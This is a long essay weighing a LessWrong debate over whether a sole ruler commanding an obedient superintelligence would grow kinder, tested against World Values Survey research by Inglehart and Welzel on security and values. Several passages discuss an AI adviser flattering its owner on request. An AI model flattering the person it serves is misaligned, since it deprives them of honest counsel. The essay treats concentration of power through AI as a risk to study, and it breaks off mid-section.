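# Would a ruler with nothing to fear become kinder? What research on security and values shows

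## The claim that safety would make a ruler kinder

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. If the first such system follows instructions and has no moral commitments of its own, much depends on who gives the instructions. In 2026, writers on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about risks from AI, argued over what would happen if one person gave all of them. That person would be a post-scarcity ruler, someone who controls a superintelligent AI and therefore faces no rivals, threats or material want. Some writers expected this safety to make the ruler kinder. Others expected the ruler's subjects to suffer, as the subjects of unaccountable rulers usually have.

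The fullest exchange was between Seth Herd, who writes about how to make AI systems do what people intend, and a writer who posts as cousin_it. They privately exchanged draft statements, revised them for about ten rounds over roughly a month, and published while still disagreeing. Herd's side outgrew the format and became a separate post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). Both would rather that nobody built an obedient superintelligence, or at least not yet, but they disagree about how bad it would be for one to have a single master.

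### Why Herd expects secure power to improve people

Herd thinks the saying that power corrupts is wrong, though he grants that it describes "a strong correlation in history to date". He blames the competition for power. Most monarchs risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they lost power, and he argues that people get worse under that kind of pressure. Without it, he writes, "secure power probably purifies".

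The argument assumes that most people wish others more good than ill, that their conduct and eventually their character follow from the circumstances they believe they are in, and that they change over a lifetime much more than is commonly thought. On this view, an obedient superintelligence would make its owner safer than anyone has ever been, with almost no need for defensive and competitive instincts. A mildly well-meaning owner would therefore first behave better and then, over decades or centuries, become a better person.

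The AI also matters as an adviser. Past rulers had courtiers with good reason to flatter them. Herd expects a superintelligence to flatter only on request, and a ruler who ordered it to soften the truth would remember giving the order. Critics would still call the ruler a tyrant and a buffoon, and the ruler would almost certainly ask the AI whether they were right. Herd concedes more in a footnote than in the main text, saying that people tend to drop acquaintances who raise painful questions and that the same tendency would lead rulers to ask their AI for flattery.

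Herd uses "purify" to mean that a person's beliefs and values become more coherent with one another. This is good for everybody else if the values were mostly kind to begin with, but he says it is very bad if they add up to something other people would hate. For most people, he expects reflection to end near what he calls libertarian utilitarianism, in which the ruler supports freedom and welfare for others but keeps a large share of resources for their own projects. He offers no study of people who reached this view after long reflection.

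Herd puts the chance of a good to very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent and the chance of a very bad one, which he describes as truly horrible, at 1 to 10 percent. The very bad cases are mainly those in which someone extremely sadistic or lacking in empathy takes control. He concedes that cruel people are overrepresented in powerful positions, and that the struggle for power favours bad people and makes them worse, but he thinks the powerful as a group are only modestly worse than average in temperament. His figures are not based on data, and he says he has spent limited time on the subject and found almost no other close analysis of it.

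### The reply from history

cousin_it starts from the record. Large imbalances of power are old, and on his reading subjects usually fared worse when the power over them was more absolute and less accountable. The same man could even treat two peoples quite differently, as Leopold II did the Belgians and the Congolese. From this cousin_it concludes that abuse depends mostly on the size of the gap in power and much less on the other details of a ruler's situation.

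If a ruler had enough territory and wealth to look after some favourite creatures without giving anything up, cousin_it asks, why would those favourites be us? The ruler could make new creatures, or keep some people and discard the rest, and nobody could appeal. A ruler who sincerely wanted to do good to everyone might still force a religion or an ideology on them; one of his examples is conversion therapy for gay people. He doesn't expect an honest AI adviser to help either, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and will refuse an AI that second-guesses them. A flattering AI will leave its owner free to drift into self-importance until other people start to seem less real.

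Herd answers the historical cases by saying that every ruler in them had something to fear or something to gain. That is true, but it also means that no historical case supports his own view. In a comment thread under *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, another LessWrong post, one commenter blamed past horrors on imbalances of power. Another argued the reverse, that rivals of similar strength fight costly wars while a single dominant power tends to see fewer of them, as the United States did from about 1990 to 2015. The second commenter thought the values of whoever holds the power matter most. The American example concerns wars between states, and a government can keep the peace abroad while mistreating people at home, so the example is weak evidence about how rulers treat their subjects. But if the holder's values do matter most, it is important to know whether safety changes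 them.

### Complacency, and a reply that changes the claim

One reader of the debate argued that Herd had the effect of comfort backwards, because comfort breeds complacency. In this reader's view, moral progress tends to come through hard work and unpleasant emotions, which people face more often through necessity or accident than because they set out to improve themselves. People often try to improve only when they feel that something is wrong with their lives and can no longer distract themselves, and a superintelligence could supply better distractions than anyone has ever had. The reader imagined giving the same power to a three-year-old, who would get whatever they asked for and meet no difficulty unless they requested one. That child would probably not grow into a decent adult, or at least not predictably.

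The reader also questioned the arithmetic behind Herd's long view. Suppose there is a small chance ε each day that the ruler asks the AI for help in becoming wiser. The chance that the ruler has still not asked after *n* days is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the centuries pass. But the ruler could also ask for some odd change to their own mind that ends all interest in moral growth. If that request has a daily chance δ, the probability that the good request comes first is about ε/(ε + δ), which is small if δ is much larger than ε, however long the ruler lives.

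Herd replied, "I don't expect anyone to change their values." He argued that the average person's values, backed by great power and intelligence, would already produce good results. A ruler would only need to care about people's welfare a tiny bit more than they want people to suffer, and then tell the AI to make life better for everyone. This is a much weaker claim than the one in his post, that rulers would become better people over time, but it may be easier to defend.

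The two claims fit into one inequality. Let *w* be the weight a ruler gives to other people's welfare, *B* the benefit that some act brings them, and *c* what the act costs the ruler in wealth, effort or safety. Let *d* stand for whatever enjoyment the ruler gives up by being kind, such as the pleasure of dominating people or of seeing everyone follow one creed. The ruler does the kind thing when

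*wB* > *c* + *d*.

If security changes a ruler's values, it raises *w*. If it only reduces what the ruler gives up by being kind, *w* stays the same and *c* falls towards zero, so even a very small *w* is enough for kindness, as long as *d* is also small. A ruler whose values had changed would stay kind if kindness again required a large sacrifice, while one who was kind only because it required little would not. Evidence that people give away more after they become rich shows that their behaviour has changed, but leaves open whether they care more about the recipients.

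Herd illustrates the cheapness argument with the last decades of serfdom in Russia. By his account, the nobles were largely selfish and rarely sadistic. They cared a little about the serfs' welfare, but not enough to impoverish themselves by freeing them. Herd says that everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models. A commenter called his argument wishful thinking, saying that bad people differ from good people in being willing to hurt somebody for a small gain, and that those who tortured and raped for profit or pleasure had shown they were willing. Herd replied that profit would be irrelevant in a world where one AI can outproduce everybody. His reply addresses *c* but not *d*, because pleasure in other people's submission does not go away when goods become free.

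*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026), by Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, argues that much of what looks like evil in dictators comes from the job. "CEV" stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what a person would want after learning any fact they liked and making themselves wiser. Anyone at the top of a narrow regime has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever they would personally prefer, so Habryka argued that freeing a dictator from the need to keep power is different from giving him more of it. A commenter replied that plenty of people enjoy dominating others and get something from terrorizing them that respect alone does not provide. Habryka thought such tastes would rarely shape a whole future, and put his confidence above 90 percent for Putin. His standard was low, though, because he was comparing a future based on Putin's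 considered wishes with an empty universe or one that ran on inhuman values.

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka from early May, gives "a very rough estimate" that 5 to 50 percent of people would go on hurting others with no threat left to justify it. It adds that such people probably reach the top more often, since the climb keeps presenting chances to gain by hurting someone. A commenter guessed that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy once all pressure is off, and that the risk for an actual ruler is nearer 10 percent. The range of these guesses, from 1 to 50 percent, suggests that nobody has measured this. The post also discusses people who are merely indifferent, who have no wish to hurt anybody but would see no reason to make themselves care. For them *w* is zero or close to it, and being kind may never occur to them, even when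 it would take little effort.

Physical safety also doesn't remove the desire for approval. Another reader pointed out to Herd that many people today are already about as safe as anyone can be and still worry about what others think of them. The reader asked whether a dictator wouldn't want to shape the culture so that people kept thinking well of him. Herd called this a good point. He thought the simplest way to win admiration would be to give people what they want, which is plausible, but he granted that a ruler could also have the AI force everyone to admire him.

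### From surveys to a ruler in five steps

Herd appeals to psychology in general and calls its support for his view indirect. He does not cite the research that looks most like direct evidence for it, the World Values Survey, which has asked people in about a hundred societies what they care about. The survey's best-known interpreter, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, attributed much of what it found to existential security, the feeling that one's survival can be taken for granted. (Writers on catastrophic risk use the same term for a condition in which humanity is unlikely to go extinct.) Inglehart (2017) held that people who have this feeling are more open to new ideas and more tolerant of outsiders, and that insecurity makes people unite behind strong leaders and reject those who are different.

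Inglehart was writing about publics, including those that rally behind leaders. A post-scarcity ruler would be more secure than anyone in Sweden, and the hope is that this security would make the ruler benevolent. A benevolent ruler gives weight to other people's welfare for its own sake, even when the ruler does not need or resemble them. Getting from Inglehart's findings to that hope takes five steps.

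1. Security changes the values of populations. Surveys that put the same questions to many countries over several decades bear on this directly.
2. It changes the values of individual adults. Inglehart (2007) tied the shift to growing up with the feeling that survival is safe, whereas a ruler would probably come to total safety well into adulthood. The relevant evidence is surveys that track generations as they age, together with experiments that make grown people safer or richer.
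3. The change is a change towards benevolence. A tolerant person may leave strangers entirely free and never lift a finger for them, so it matters whether the values in the surveys go along with trust, giving and help to people outside one's own group.
4. The effect holds for people with power. Studies of the rich bear on this, as do laboratory experiments that hand some participants power over others and, in some cases, threaten to take it away.
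5. It holds when nobody can punish them. No experiment can create that condition in full. What remains is the record of rulers, and in particular how they behaved when their hold on office was firm and when they had little need of the people they ruled.

The claim that safety would change a ruler's values depends on all five steps being true. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 percent. Herd's fallback requires less, because a ruler who loses nothing by being kind does not have to change. The first three steps could fail and the subjects might still do well. But that would depend on the ruler having some goodwill to start with, and on power neither weakening it nor making the ruler want something worse.

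## The theory of how security changes values

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe*, a 1971 article about six West European countries, Inglehart first argued that security changes people's values. He started from the idea that people pursue goals in order, giving most attention to their most important unmet need. A man lost in the desert thinks about almost nothing except water. Once he has plenty, he takes it for granted and looks for food, and once he has enough to eat, he builds up a margin of economic safety. Later he may want possessions mainly to raise his standing among people who own less. Inglehart thought that large groups in Western Europe had passed even this stage and now pursued goals largely unrelated to economic security. Drawing on the psychologist Abraham Maslow, he expected them to care more about belonging and intellectual and aesthetic satisfaction.

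To find such people, Inglehart helped design a 1970 survey that asked respondents to pick two of four goals for their country. He called those who chose keeping order and fighting rising prices "acquisitive", and those who chose free speech and a greater say in political decisions "post-bourgeois", a label he later changed to "postmaterialist".

### Scarcity and upbringing

Inglehart's *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (2007) divided the theory into two hypotheses. According to the scarcity hypothesis, people value most what is in short supply, so safety and income matter less to them once they can count on both. Inglehart compared this to diminishing marginal utility, the economic principle that an extra unit of something is worth less to someone who already has a lot of it.

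Security could change what people value or only what they do. Suppose a person's satisfaction is log *s* + log *f*, where *s* is safety and *f* is freedom. An extra unit of safety adds about 1/*s*, so someone who becomes ten times safer will give up only a tenth as much freedom for it. That person will behave differently and rank national goals differently in a survey, but their satisfaction still follows the same formula. Inglehart wrote that virtually everyone aspires to freedom and autonomy, and that people's circumstances determine how high a priority they give them. On its own, the scarcity hypothesis describes a change of priorities that renewed danger would reverse. The formula also leaves out other people's welfare, and someone can want belonging, esteem and intellectual satisfaction without caring much about strangers.

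Inglehart added that a person's sense of security matters more than income. He did not expect Kuwait to have an especially high share of postmaterialists, because the Gulf oil states had high incomes but also inequality and ineffective government, and many people there had not grown up taking survival for granted.

The socialization hypothesis is that people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. In 1971 Inglehart gave what he called an extreme example, a miser who grew up poor, saw hard work and thrift as the way out, and kept accumulating money long after he had enough. Inglehart thought adults could still change their basic values, but that such a change becomes much less likely after a person grows up and probably less likely still with age.

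Together the hypotheses predict that a society's average values change slowly through cohort replacement, as older generations die and younger ones take their place. Suppose that 10 percent of people who grew up in hardship hold postmaterialist values, against 50 percent of those who grew up in safety, and that each year people who grew up in safety replace 2 percent of an adult population that all grew up in hardship. The national share then rises by 0.8 percentage points a year. After 25 years it has gone from 10 to 30 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A trend toward tolerance in national surveys therefore can't show how one adult would respond to safety.

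The theory also predicts differences between countries that a simple link between wealth and values would not. Britain was the richest country in Europe before the Second World War, but after the war its economy grew about half as fast as its neighbours' economies. Inglehart therefore expected older Britons to be more post-bourgeois than older people on the continent, and the gap between young and old to be smaller in Britain. In the 1970 survey, that gap was 9 percentage points in Britain and 18 to 24 in the other five countries.

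Adults' answers do change in the short term. A burst of inflation makes every generation more materialist for a while, but Inglehart expected their answers to return to earlier levels once the inflation passed. Some political attitudes seem less stable than these values. *Insecurity and political values in the Arab world*, which uses surveys from 13 countries, concludes that support for democracy and trust in politics can shift rapidly when people feel insecure. This counts against a very strict version of the socialization hypothesis. But the article is about the effects of feeling threatened, and adults who become safe may not change their views as quickly.

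### Outsiders and religion

Inglehart explained intolerance in much the same way. Humanity has lived just above starvation for most of its existence. If a tribe's land barely feeds its members and another tribe moves in, perhaps only one of them will survive, so hostility to the newcomers is realistic. In *Cultural Evolution*, Inglehart called this hostility, and the rallying behind strong leaders that goes with it, the "Authoritarian Reflex". People can show it even when they have enough to eat. He attributed recent xenophobic movements in rich countries, where resources are abundant, to insecurity from growing inequality.

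This part of the theory helps Herd most. If people are hostile because they compete for scarce things, a ruler who can't lose anything to outsiders has no reason to be hostile to them. But Inglehart didn't explain what strong leaders themselves want, and his argument doesn't cover a ruler who enjoys dominating others.

In *Sacred and Secular*, Inglehart and the political scientist Pippa Norris extended the theory to religion. They argued that people who feel vulnerable turn to religion for reassurance, so religion should weaken as life becomes safer. People in rich countries have become more secular over the past half century. But the world as a whole has more people with traditional religious views than ever, because secular societies have few children.

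Molteni (2024) reviewed the tests of this theory in *Rising Security and Religious Decline*. Safer countries are less religious on average, but there is much less evidence that individuals become less religious when their own lives get safer. Molteni concluded that if security has an effect, it probably occurs during upbringing. He also suspected a threshold. Moving from Rwanda's level of security to Sweden's probably matters, whereas the difference between France and Belgium does not. Religious belief differs from kindness, so Molteni's conclusion may not apply to kindness, but his review shows that a pattern can be strong among countries and weak among individuals.

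### Welzel's ladder of freedoms

Christian Welzel, a political scientist who often worked with Inglehart, argued in *Freedom Rising* (2013) that secure people care more about freedom because they can now use it. Inglehart's explanation was that their more pressing needs have been met.

*Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) reduces Welzel's theory to two premises. The first is that guaranteed freedoms are more useful to some people than to others. A right to choose one's occupation, for example, helps someone with savings and a degree much more than a farmer who can't read and has nowhere else to go. The second is that people tend to value what is useful in their circumstances, which Welzel calls the utility-value link. He thinks this link evolved, because a species whose values had lost touch with reality would probably have died out.

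*Evolution, Empowerment and Emancipation* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2013) uses the term "action resources" for the means that make freedom useful, such as income, education and connections to other people. As ordinary people acquire more of them, a society climbs what Welzel calls the utility ladder of freedoms. Freedoms become useful, people come to value them, and eventually a government has more to lose by denying them than by guaranteeing them. Along the way, people acquire emancipative values, meaning support for personal autonomy, gender equality, free choice in private life and a say in public life.

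This fits a post-scarcity ruler less well than it first seems, even though such a ruler would have more resources than anyone in history. The freedoms on Welzel's ladder are universal, so a person who supports them also supports other people's. Welzel and Inglehart argue that this is easier when other people do the same. Where most people have some money and education, they all have a use for the same guarantees, so each has a reason to recognise the freedom of the rest. They can also put pressure on the government together. Welzel and Inglehart derive a "solidarity thesis" from this, which holds that resources people have in common with most of their society strengthen emancipative values more than resources they have beyond what everyone else has.

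A test of the thesis compared each country's general level of resources with how far each respondent stood above or below it. The country's level had the larger effect for income, education and connections alike. In the 2015 models of attitudes to sexual freedom, more educated people were also more supportive, but the general character of the society mattered more.

These results fit the thesis but do not establish it. Rich countries differ from poor ones in their laws, schools and media, and any of these could produce the same pattern. The measure of national wealth was income per head, an average that can be high even where a few people own most of the wealth.

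Welzel's history of the ladder also depends on dispersed power. He argues that it began in cool, rainy regions such as north-western Europe, where everyone had access to fresh water, so no ruler could control people by controlling the supply. Rulers there competed with one another and had to grant concessions in return for tribute. One person in command of a superintelligence would have no such rivals and no need to grant concessions.

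### A ruler who becomes safe at 55

The scarcity hypothesis predicts that a ruler who gains total security at 55, after thirty years of fighting rivals, will soften. Safety is no longer scarce, so the ruler should think less about enemies and reserves, and more about company, reputation and ideas. Alexander, Welzel and Inglehart (2013), in *Rising Support for Reproductive Freedoms*, cite some experimental psychology consistent with this prediction. People who faced a threat concentrated on avoiding failure, while people who saw something to gain became more willing to experiment. They add that a person's longer experience of threat or opportunity limits such shifts. After thirty years of rivalry, those limits might be narrow.

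The ruler would also have to feel safe, and someone who has survived by distrusting everybody may not trust a machine either. A person who gets this far has probably been rich for decades. If there is a threshold like the one Molteni suspects for religion, the ruler passed it long ago, and material security has already had most of its effect. The ruler newly gains security of tenure, meaning that losing power has become very unlikely or would do the ruler little harm. Inglehart's theory was about whether people could count on surviving, and it may not extend to whether they can count on staying in power. The man in the desert, once he had eaten, went through a period of wanting to stand above his neighbours, and a ruler could stay at that stage indefinitely.

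The socialization hypothesis predicts that the ruler will change little and will keep looking for plots, just as the miser kept hoarding. However, Inglehart placed the formative years before adulthood, so if he was right, the thirty years of rivalry should not have changed the ruler's basic values much either. At 55, the ruler would still hold most of the values formed in childhood, whether that childhood was safe and comfortable or marked by hunger or violence.

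This is awkward for Herd's argument, which depends on adults changing easily in both directions, becoming worse under rivalry and better in safety. He could still be right about behaviour, because a ruler with no rivals left has nobody to purge, whatever the ruler's values are.

Inglehart did describe one way older people change quickly. Tolerance of gay people spread slowly at first, as younger generations replaced older ones. Once it seemed to be the majority view in rich countries, the pressure to conform began to favour it, and views changed much faster. By 2015 a majority of the US Supreme Court supported same-sex marriage, and according to Inglehart "even elderly judges wanted to be on the right side of history". This pressure works on people who need others' approval. The ruler might want their approval but would not need it, and could probably decide what the majority view would be.

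Welzel's mechanism may not apply to the ruler. A guarantee of freedom for everyone protects ordinary citizens from other people but takes away their chance to interfere with others. Among people of roughly equal power, the protection is usually worth more than the lost chance to interfere, so the guarantee is useful to nearly everyone. The ruler already has complete protection, so the guarantee would add none, and it would take away the ruler's chance to make people do whatever the ruler might ever want. The ruler also has no equals whose recognition would be worth having in exchange.

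If people come to value what is useful to them, the ruler could even move away from emancipative values, valuing their own freedom but seeing no use in anyone else's. Welzel never drew this conclusion. He was explaining the values of whole populations, and everyone he surveyed had equals.

### An heir who grew up safe

Suppose the ruler hands power to a child who was born after the takeover and has never known danger or want. Inglehart's hypotheses then lead to the same prediction. The heir was secure during the years when values form, and those values should last, so the heir should care less than the parent about order and wealth and more about self-expression. The parent might slow this change by passing on their values, but Inglehart expected inherited values to erode gradually when they conflict with people's own experience.

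Welzel's theory suggests that the heir would be a worse ruler than the parent, the opposite of what Inglehart's theory suggests. The parent spent five decades among people who could help or obstruct them, and may have grown up in a society where most people had some use for freedom and recognised one another's freedom. Someone like that could have learned to value other people's freedom while doing so was still useful. The heir has never needed anybody's recognition and has always had far more than everyone else.

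Hereditary monarchs are the closest real cases, though few of them grew up in anything close to complete safety. Inglehart noted in 1971 that there had always been at least a few people secure enough to put other things ahead of acquiring wealth. His point was about their priorities and doesn't imply that they treated others well. The Russian nobles in Herd's example, who lived off serfs, presumably belonged to this group.

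### Centuries of secure life

An optimist can reply that Inglehart based his theory on people with ordinary lifespans, and that nobody has tested it on someone who lives securely for centuries. The evidence is incomplete even for ordinary lifespans. Inglehart conceded in 2007 that showing long-term change directly would require surveys of rich and poor countries from the previous sixty or seventy years, and these do not exist.

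The 2015 article by Alexander and colleagues gives the optimist some support. Over nearly thirty years in eleven rich countries, each generation became more accepting of sexual freedom as it aged, though the differences between generations remained. So adults do change their views on some questions, at least when the society around them is changing too. The researchers did not follow the same individuals from one survey to the next, and they called the process in between a "black box".

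Welzel's theory begins with longer lives. When people expect to live longer, education and other long-term investments become more attractive, and people come to see life as a source of opportunities. A ruler who expected to live for centuries would have an even longer time horizon. This might make the ruler more patient and curious, but the ruler would still have no equals.

How much extra time helps depends on whether people remain able to change. Suppose that each year a secure adult closes 0.5 percent of the remaining gap between their values and those a safe upbringing would have given them. A ruler would then close about 10 percent of the original gap in a 20-year reign and about 63 percent in a 200-year reign.

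But Inglehart thought that change probably keeps becoming less likely with age. If the yearly rate halves every 20 years, the ruler will cover at most about 13 percent of the distance, however long they live. The better assumption may depend on why adults change so little. If the cause is an ageing brain, a superintelligence might be able to treat it, but if people settle into their values because they have lived by them for decades, more decades could make the ruler harder to change.

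## What the World Values Survey found

Inglehart and Welzel relied mainly on the World Values Survey. Its researchers have interviewed more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, an announcement by the Policy Institute at King's College London. The interviews come in waves that last several years. In each wave, a team in every participating country asks a new national sample of adults a common set of questions.

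The survey draws a new sample for each wave, so researchers can't use it to follow one person through life. A sample of about a thousand adults will also almost never include a billionaire or a head of government.

The World Values Survey grew out of the European Values Study, which began in 16 countries in 1981 and was repeated in 1990, 1999, 2008 and 2017, as the Swiss research centre FORS notes in *EVS in a nutshell*. The two surveys now share core questions, and researchers often merge their data. The eighth wave of the world survey started in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* project page, and is due to finish in 2026. Several European countries were interviewing for the European Values Study by October 2026, according to its *Survey 2026*, and others will follow in 2027. The main findings come from earlier waves, which ended in 2022.

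### How twelve answers become one score

Inglehart's measure of self-expression values places people on a scale from concern with survival to tolerance, trust, participation and quality of life. Welzel later refined it into an index of emancipative values, made up of twelve questions in four groups. The *Online Appendix* to Welzel's *Freedom Rising* gives the wording and scoring.

| Group | What respondents say | Score for each answer |
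|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Which qualities children should learn at home | 1 for naming independence, 1 for naming imagination, 1 for leaving out obedience |
| Equality | Whether men have more right to scarce jobs, whether university matters more for boys, and whether men make better political leaders | 0 to 1, rising with disagreement |
| Choice | How justifiable homosexuality, abortion and divorce are, from 1 to 10 | (answer − 1) / 9 |
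| Voice | Whether free speech, a say in government and a say at work and in the community are among the country's most important goals | 1 for a first choice, 0.5 for a second, otherwise 0 |

The score for a group is the average of its three answers, and the index is the average of the four groups.

Take a woman who wants children to learn independence and imagination and does not mention obedience. She scores 1.0 for autonomy. She disagrees that men have more right to scarce jobs (1) and that university matters more for boys (0.75), but agrees that men make better political leaders (0.25), so her equality score is 0.67. She gives divorce a 7, homosexuality a 3 and abortion a 2, which become 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11 and average 0.33. She chooses a say in government as her first goal and free speech as her second, which gives her (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5 for voice. Her index score is

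(1.0 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.63.

Her score is high. In a Moscow presentation of *Freedom Rising*, Welzel (2014) sorted about 250,000 respondents into tenths of the scale. About 84 percent were in lower tenths than hers and 7 percent in higher ones. Yet she thinks abortion is almost never justifiable, and someone with quite different opinions could get the same score.

Scores in the four groups are also much more closely correlated across countries than across individuals. Alexander and colleagues found that people's views on choice correlated at only .23 to .33 with their scores in the other groups, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For national averages, the correlations were .59 to .73. So the fact that someone has come to accept divorce is a fairly poor guide to what else they will accept. Whether any of these answers measure concern for other people is a separate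 question.

### Wealth and good government

In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) compared self-expression values with national income per head in 86 societies and found a correlation of .81. Income accounted for about two thirds of the variation between countries. Among the 29 richest societies, the correlation was only .43, and income accounted for less than a fifth of the variation.

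Some of that drop is expected, because a correlation usually shrinks when the countries compared are more alike. But the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income with schooling and life expectancy, correlated at .75 with these values in both groups. So among rich countries, long lives and education seem to be more closely associated with self-expression than extra income is.

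Lawful and uncorrupt government had a correlation of .82 with self-expression values, about the same as income, so we cannot tell from these figures which of the two matters more. A post-scarcity ruler would have the income but would not live under anybody else's laws. Inglehart and Welzel thought security was only part of the explanation and that modern jobs mattered too, because many people in rich economies have to use their own judgement at work instead of following a routine set by their bosses.

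### The gap between generations

Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, studied the same six countries as in his first article. In 1970, materialists, who put order and stable prices first, outnumbered postmaterialists by 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists among those under 25.

Over 35 years, most generations became slightly more postmaterialist, rather than turning materialist as they aged. As the oldest people died, the overall balance moved from four materialists for every postmaterialist to a narrow postmaterialist lead. Inglehart also found that young and old people had much the same values in poor countries whose economies had grown little for fifty years. If ageing made people materialist, the old should have been more materialist than the young there too.

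The shift then slowed. Europeans born after 1965 were no more postmaterialist than those born in the previous twenty years, and perhaps slightly less. Inglehart pointed out that most people's real incomes had hardly grown, governments had cut welfare and many young people were out of work. This fits the theory well, since values stopped changing at about the time security stopped rising.

Alexander and colleagues tried to test the role of upbringing more widely, using 510 groups from 85 countries, each made up of people born in the same country in the same period. Conditions during a group's youth explained 32 percent of the variation in its later support for sexual freedom, beyond what they shared with democracy. Democracy alone explained 7 percent. However, the researchers had to measure those conditions by literacy and by how many people lived in cities. Both are loose substitutes for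 feeling safe, and schools and cities might make people more tolerant in other ways.

Older people's answers changed as well. Welzel roughly estimates that the emancipative values index rose by about .05 per decade within generations. If that average applied to the United States, each American generation would have gained .125 in 25 years, while the national score rose by .17. Most of the American change would then have come from people who were already adults or soon would be, rather than from young people replacing old people. That is more adult change than the socialization hypothesis would suggest.

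### Which countries changed

The national scores show how uneven the change was.

| Country | First score | Score in 2005–07 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | .41 (1981–83) | .75 | +.34 |
| United States | .34 (1981–83) | .51 | +.17 |
| Japan | .36 (1981–83) | .51 | +.15 |
| Argentina | .38 (1981–83) | .50 | +.12 |
| Mexico | .45 (1989–91) | .45 | 0 |
| Russia | .39 (1989–91) | .39 | 0 |
| Turkey | .34 (1989–91) | .30 | −.04 |
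| China | .43 (1989–91) | .34 | −.09 |

Among the countries with long enough records, Welzel counted 42 whose scores had changed by more than .05. Scores rose in 41 of them and fell only in China.

Critics of Welzel replied that most of the rise took place in countries that were already free. Their figures are in an *Online Appendix* (2022) to *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, a *Journal of Democracy* article. For 29 countries that the monitoring organisation Freedom House had not rated as free in 1995, the average rose from .35 in the first survey after 1990 to .36 in the latest. Colombia gained .14, but Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan each lost .09. Leaving out India and China, whose large populations could have dominated a weighted average, did not change the trend.

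The critics also objected to Welzel's estimates for the decades before surveys began. He had assumed that today's gap between old and young reflects past change, and then subtracted a further amount for each earlier decade. They argued that this method produces a rising line whatever people thought at the time. It even showed Rwandans becoming more emancipative in the decade of the genocide. The objection seems right to me about the early estimates, but it doesn't apply to the increases that interviewers recorded in rich democracies.

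To account for the flat trend elsewhere, Inglehart wrote in 2008 that India and China were still in an early industrial phase in which materialism rises, and that their values would shift once a generation had grown up taking survival for granted. He may be right, but this also means that decades of growth without any change in values would not count against the theory, at least for now.

### Rich Western countries moved away from the rest

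Jackson and Medvedev (2024) asked whether the world's cultures were becoming more alike. They used the answers of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures, collected between 1981 and 2022, and picked 40 questions about values that had appeared in all seven waves of the survey. The national averages had moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

Countries diverged most on tolerance and self-expression. The spread of opinion on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141 percent, and the spread on whether children should learn obedience grew by 42 percent. In their first surveys, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest ones, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did. Most of the widening happened before about 2010, and it slowed after that.

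Throughout these forty years, countries with similar incomes also held similar values, which partly supports Inglehart. But the countries that moved furthest from the world's typical answers were mostly rich Western ones. Higher income went with more distinctive values in Europe, but Jackson and Medvedev found no clear link of that kind in Asia or Africa. Geographic closeness also became a better predictor of similar values than it had been in the 1980s.

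Hong Kong and Canada make a useful comparison, because income per head in both went from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' acceptance of homosexuality rose from .49 to .74, and Hong Kong's rose from .29 to .44. If wealth alone drove the change, the two should have moved by about the same amount. Instead the gap between them grew by half. Hong Kong did become more tolerant, so wealth may well have had some effect there too, but something else must have decided how large it was. (The handover from Britain to China in 1997 is one candidate.)

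Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth and influence may have led some non-Western countries to affirm their own traditions, but they do not test this. If the idea is right and also applies to a post-scarcity ruler, security would strengthen whatever outlook the ruler already had. That would be close to the coherence that Herd expects secure power to bring, with the same danger if the outlook was cruel. However, national pride may have no close equivalent in a person who has no rivals left.

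### Europe's new divide

Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, studied 46 European and former Soviet countries between 1990 and 2014 and found a similar split. At the end of the Cold War, which side of the Iron Curtain a country had been on was a poor predictor of its people's values. Russians and Belgians scored about the same on emancipative values, Belarusians were more liberal than the French or Italians, and Poles were less liberal than Turks.

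Two decades later, scores had risen in every country of the European Union except Finland and Greece. They had fallen in every member of the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of former Soviet states led by Russia. On a scale from 0 to 100, countries oriented towards the West gained about 0.38 points a year and the Eurasian members lost about 0.28. Over twenty years that adds up to a difference of about 13 points.

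Akaliyski and Welzel doubt that economic decline is enough to explain the gap between the blocs, even though living standards collapsed in much of the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. By their figures, Russia's output per head more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2011. The gap was still 0.40 points a year, down from 0.66, after they accounted for income, health and schooling.

They attribute the rest to identity. Tolerance of gay people and equality for women had come to stand for the West. Governments that wanted to join the West encouraged these values, while governments that saw it as a rival used schools and the media to discourage them. The split largely followed religion. Support for these values rose in Catholic and Protestant countries, stayed about level in Orthodox ones and fell in most Muslim ones. But religion did not determine a country's direction. Support rose strongly in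 Albania, which has a Muslim majority and was seeking to join the EU.

I find the identity explanation plausible but hard to confirm. The Eurasian bloc has only five members, and the researchers had to infer people's identities from measures such as trust between nations and support for joining one bloc or the other. Growing up in the chaos of the 1990s could also have left Russians feeling insecure long after their incomes recovered, as the socialization hypothesis would predict. On either explanation, economic growth did not make these populations more emancipative while their rulers promoted opposing values.

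### Oil monarchies, the United States and East Asia

Some rich countries fit Inglehart's pattern badly, most clearly the Gulf oil monarchies, which are very wealthy but lack the secular and tolerant outlook of northern Europe. In some Middle Eastern countries, people have even become more religious as they have become richer.

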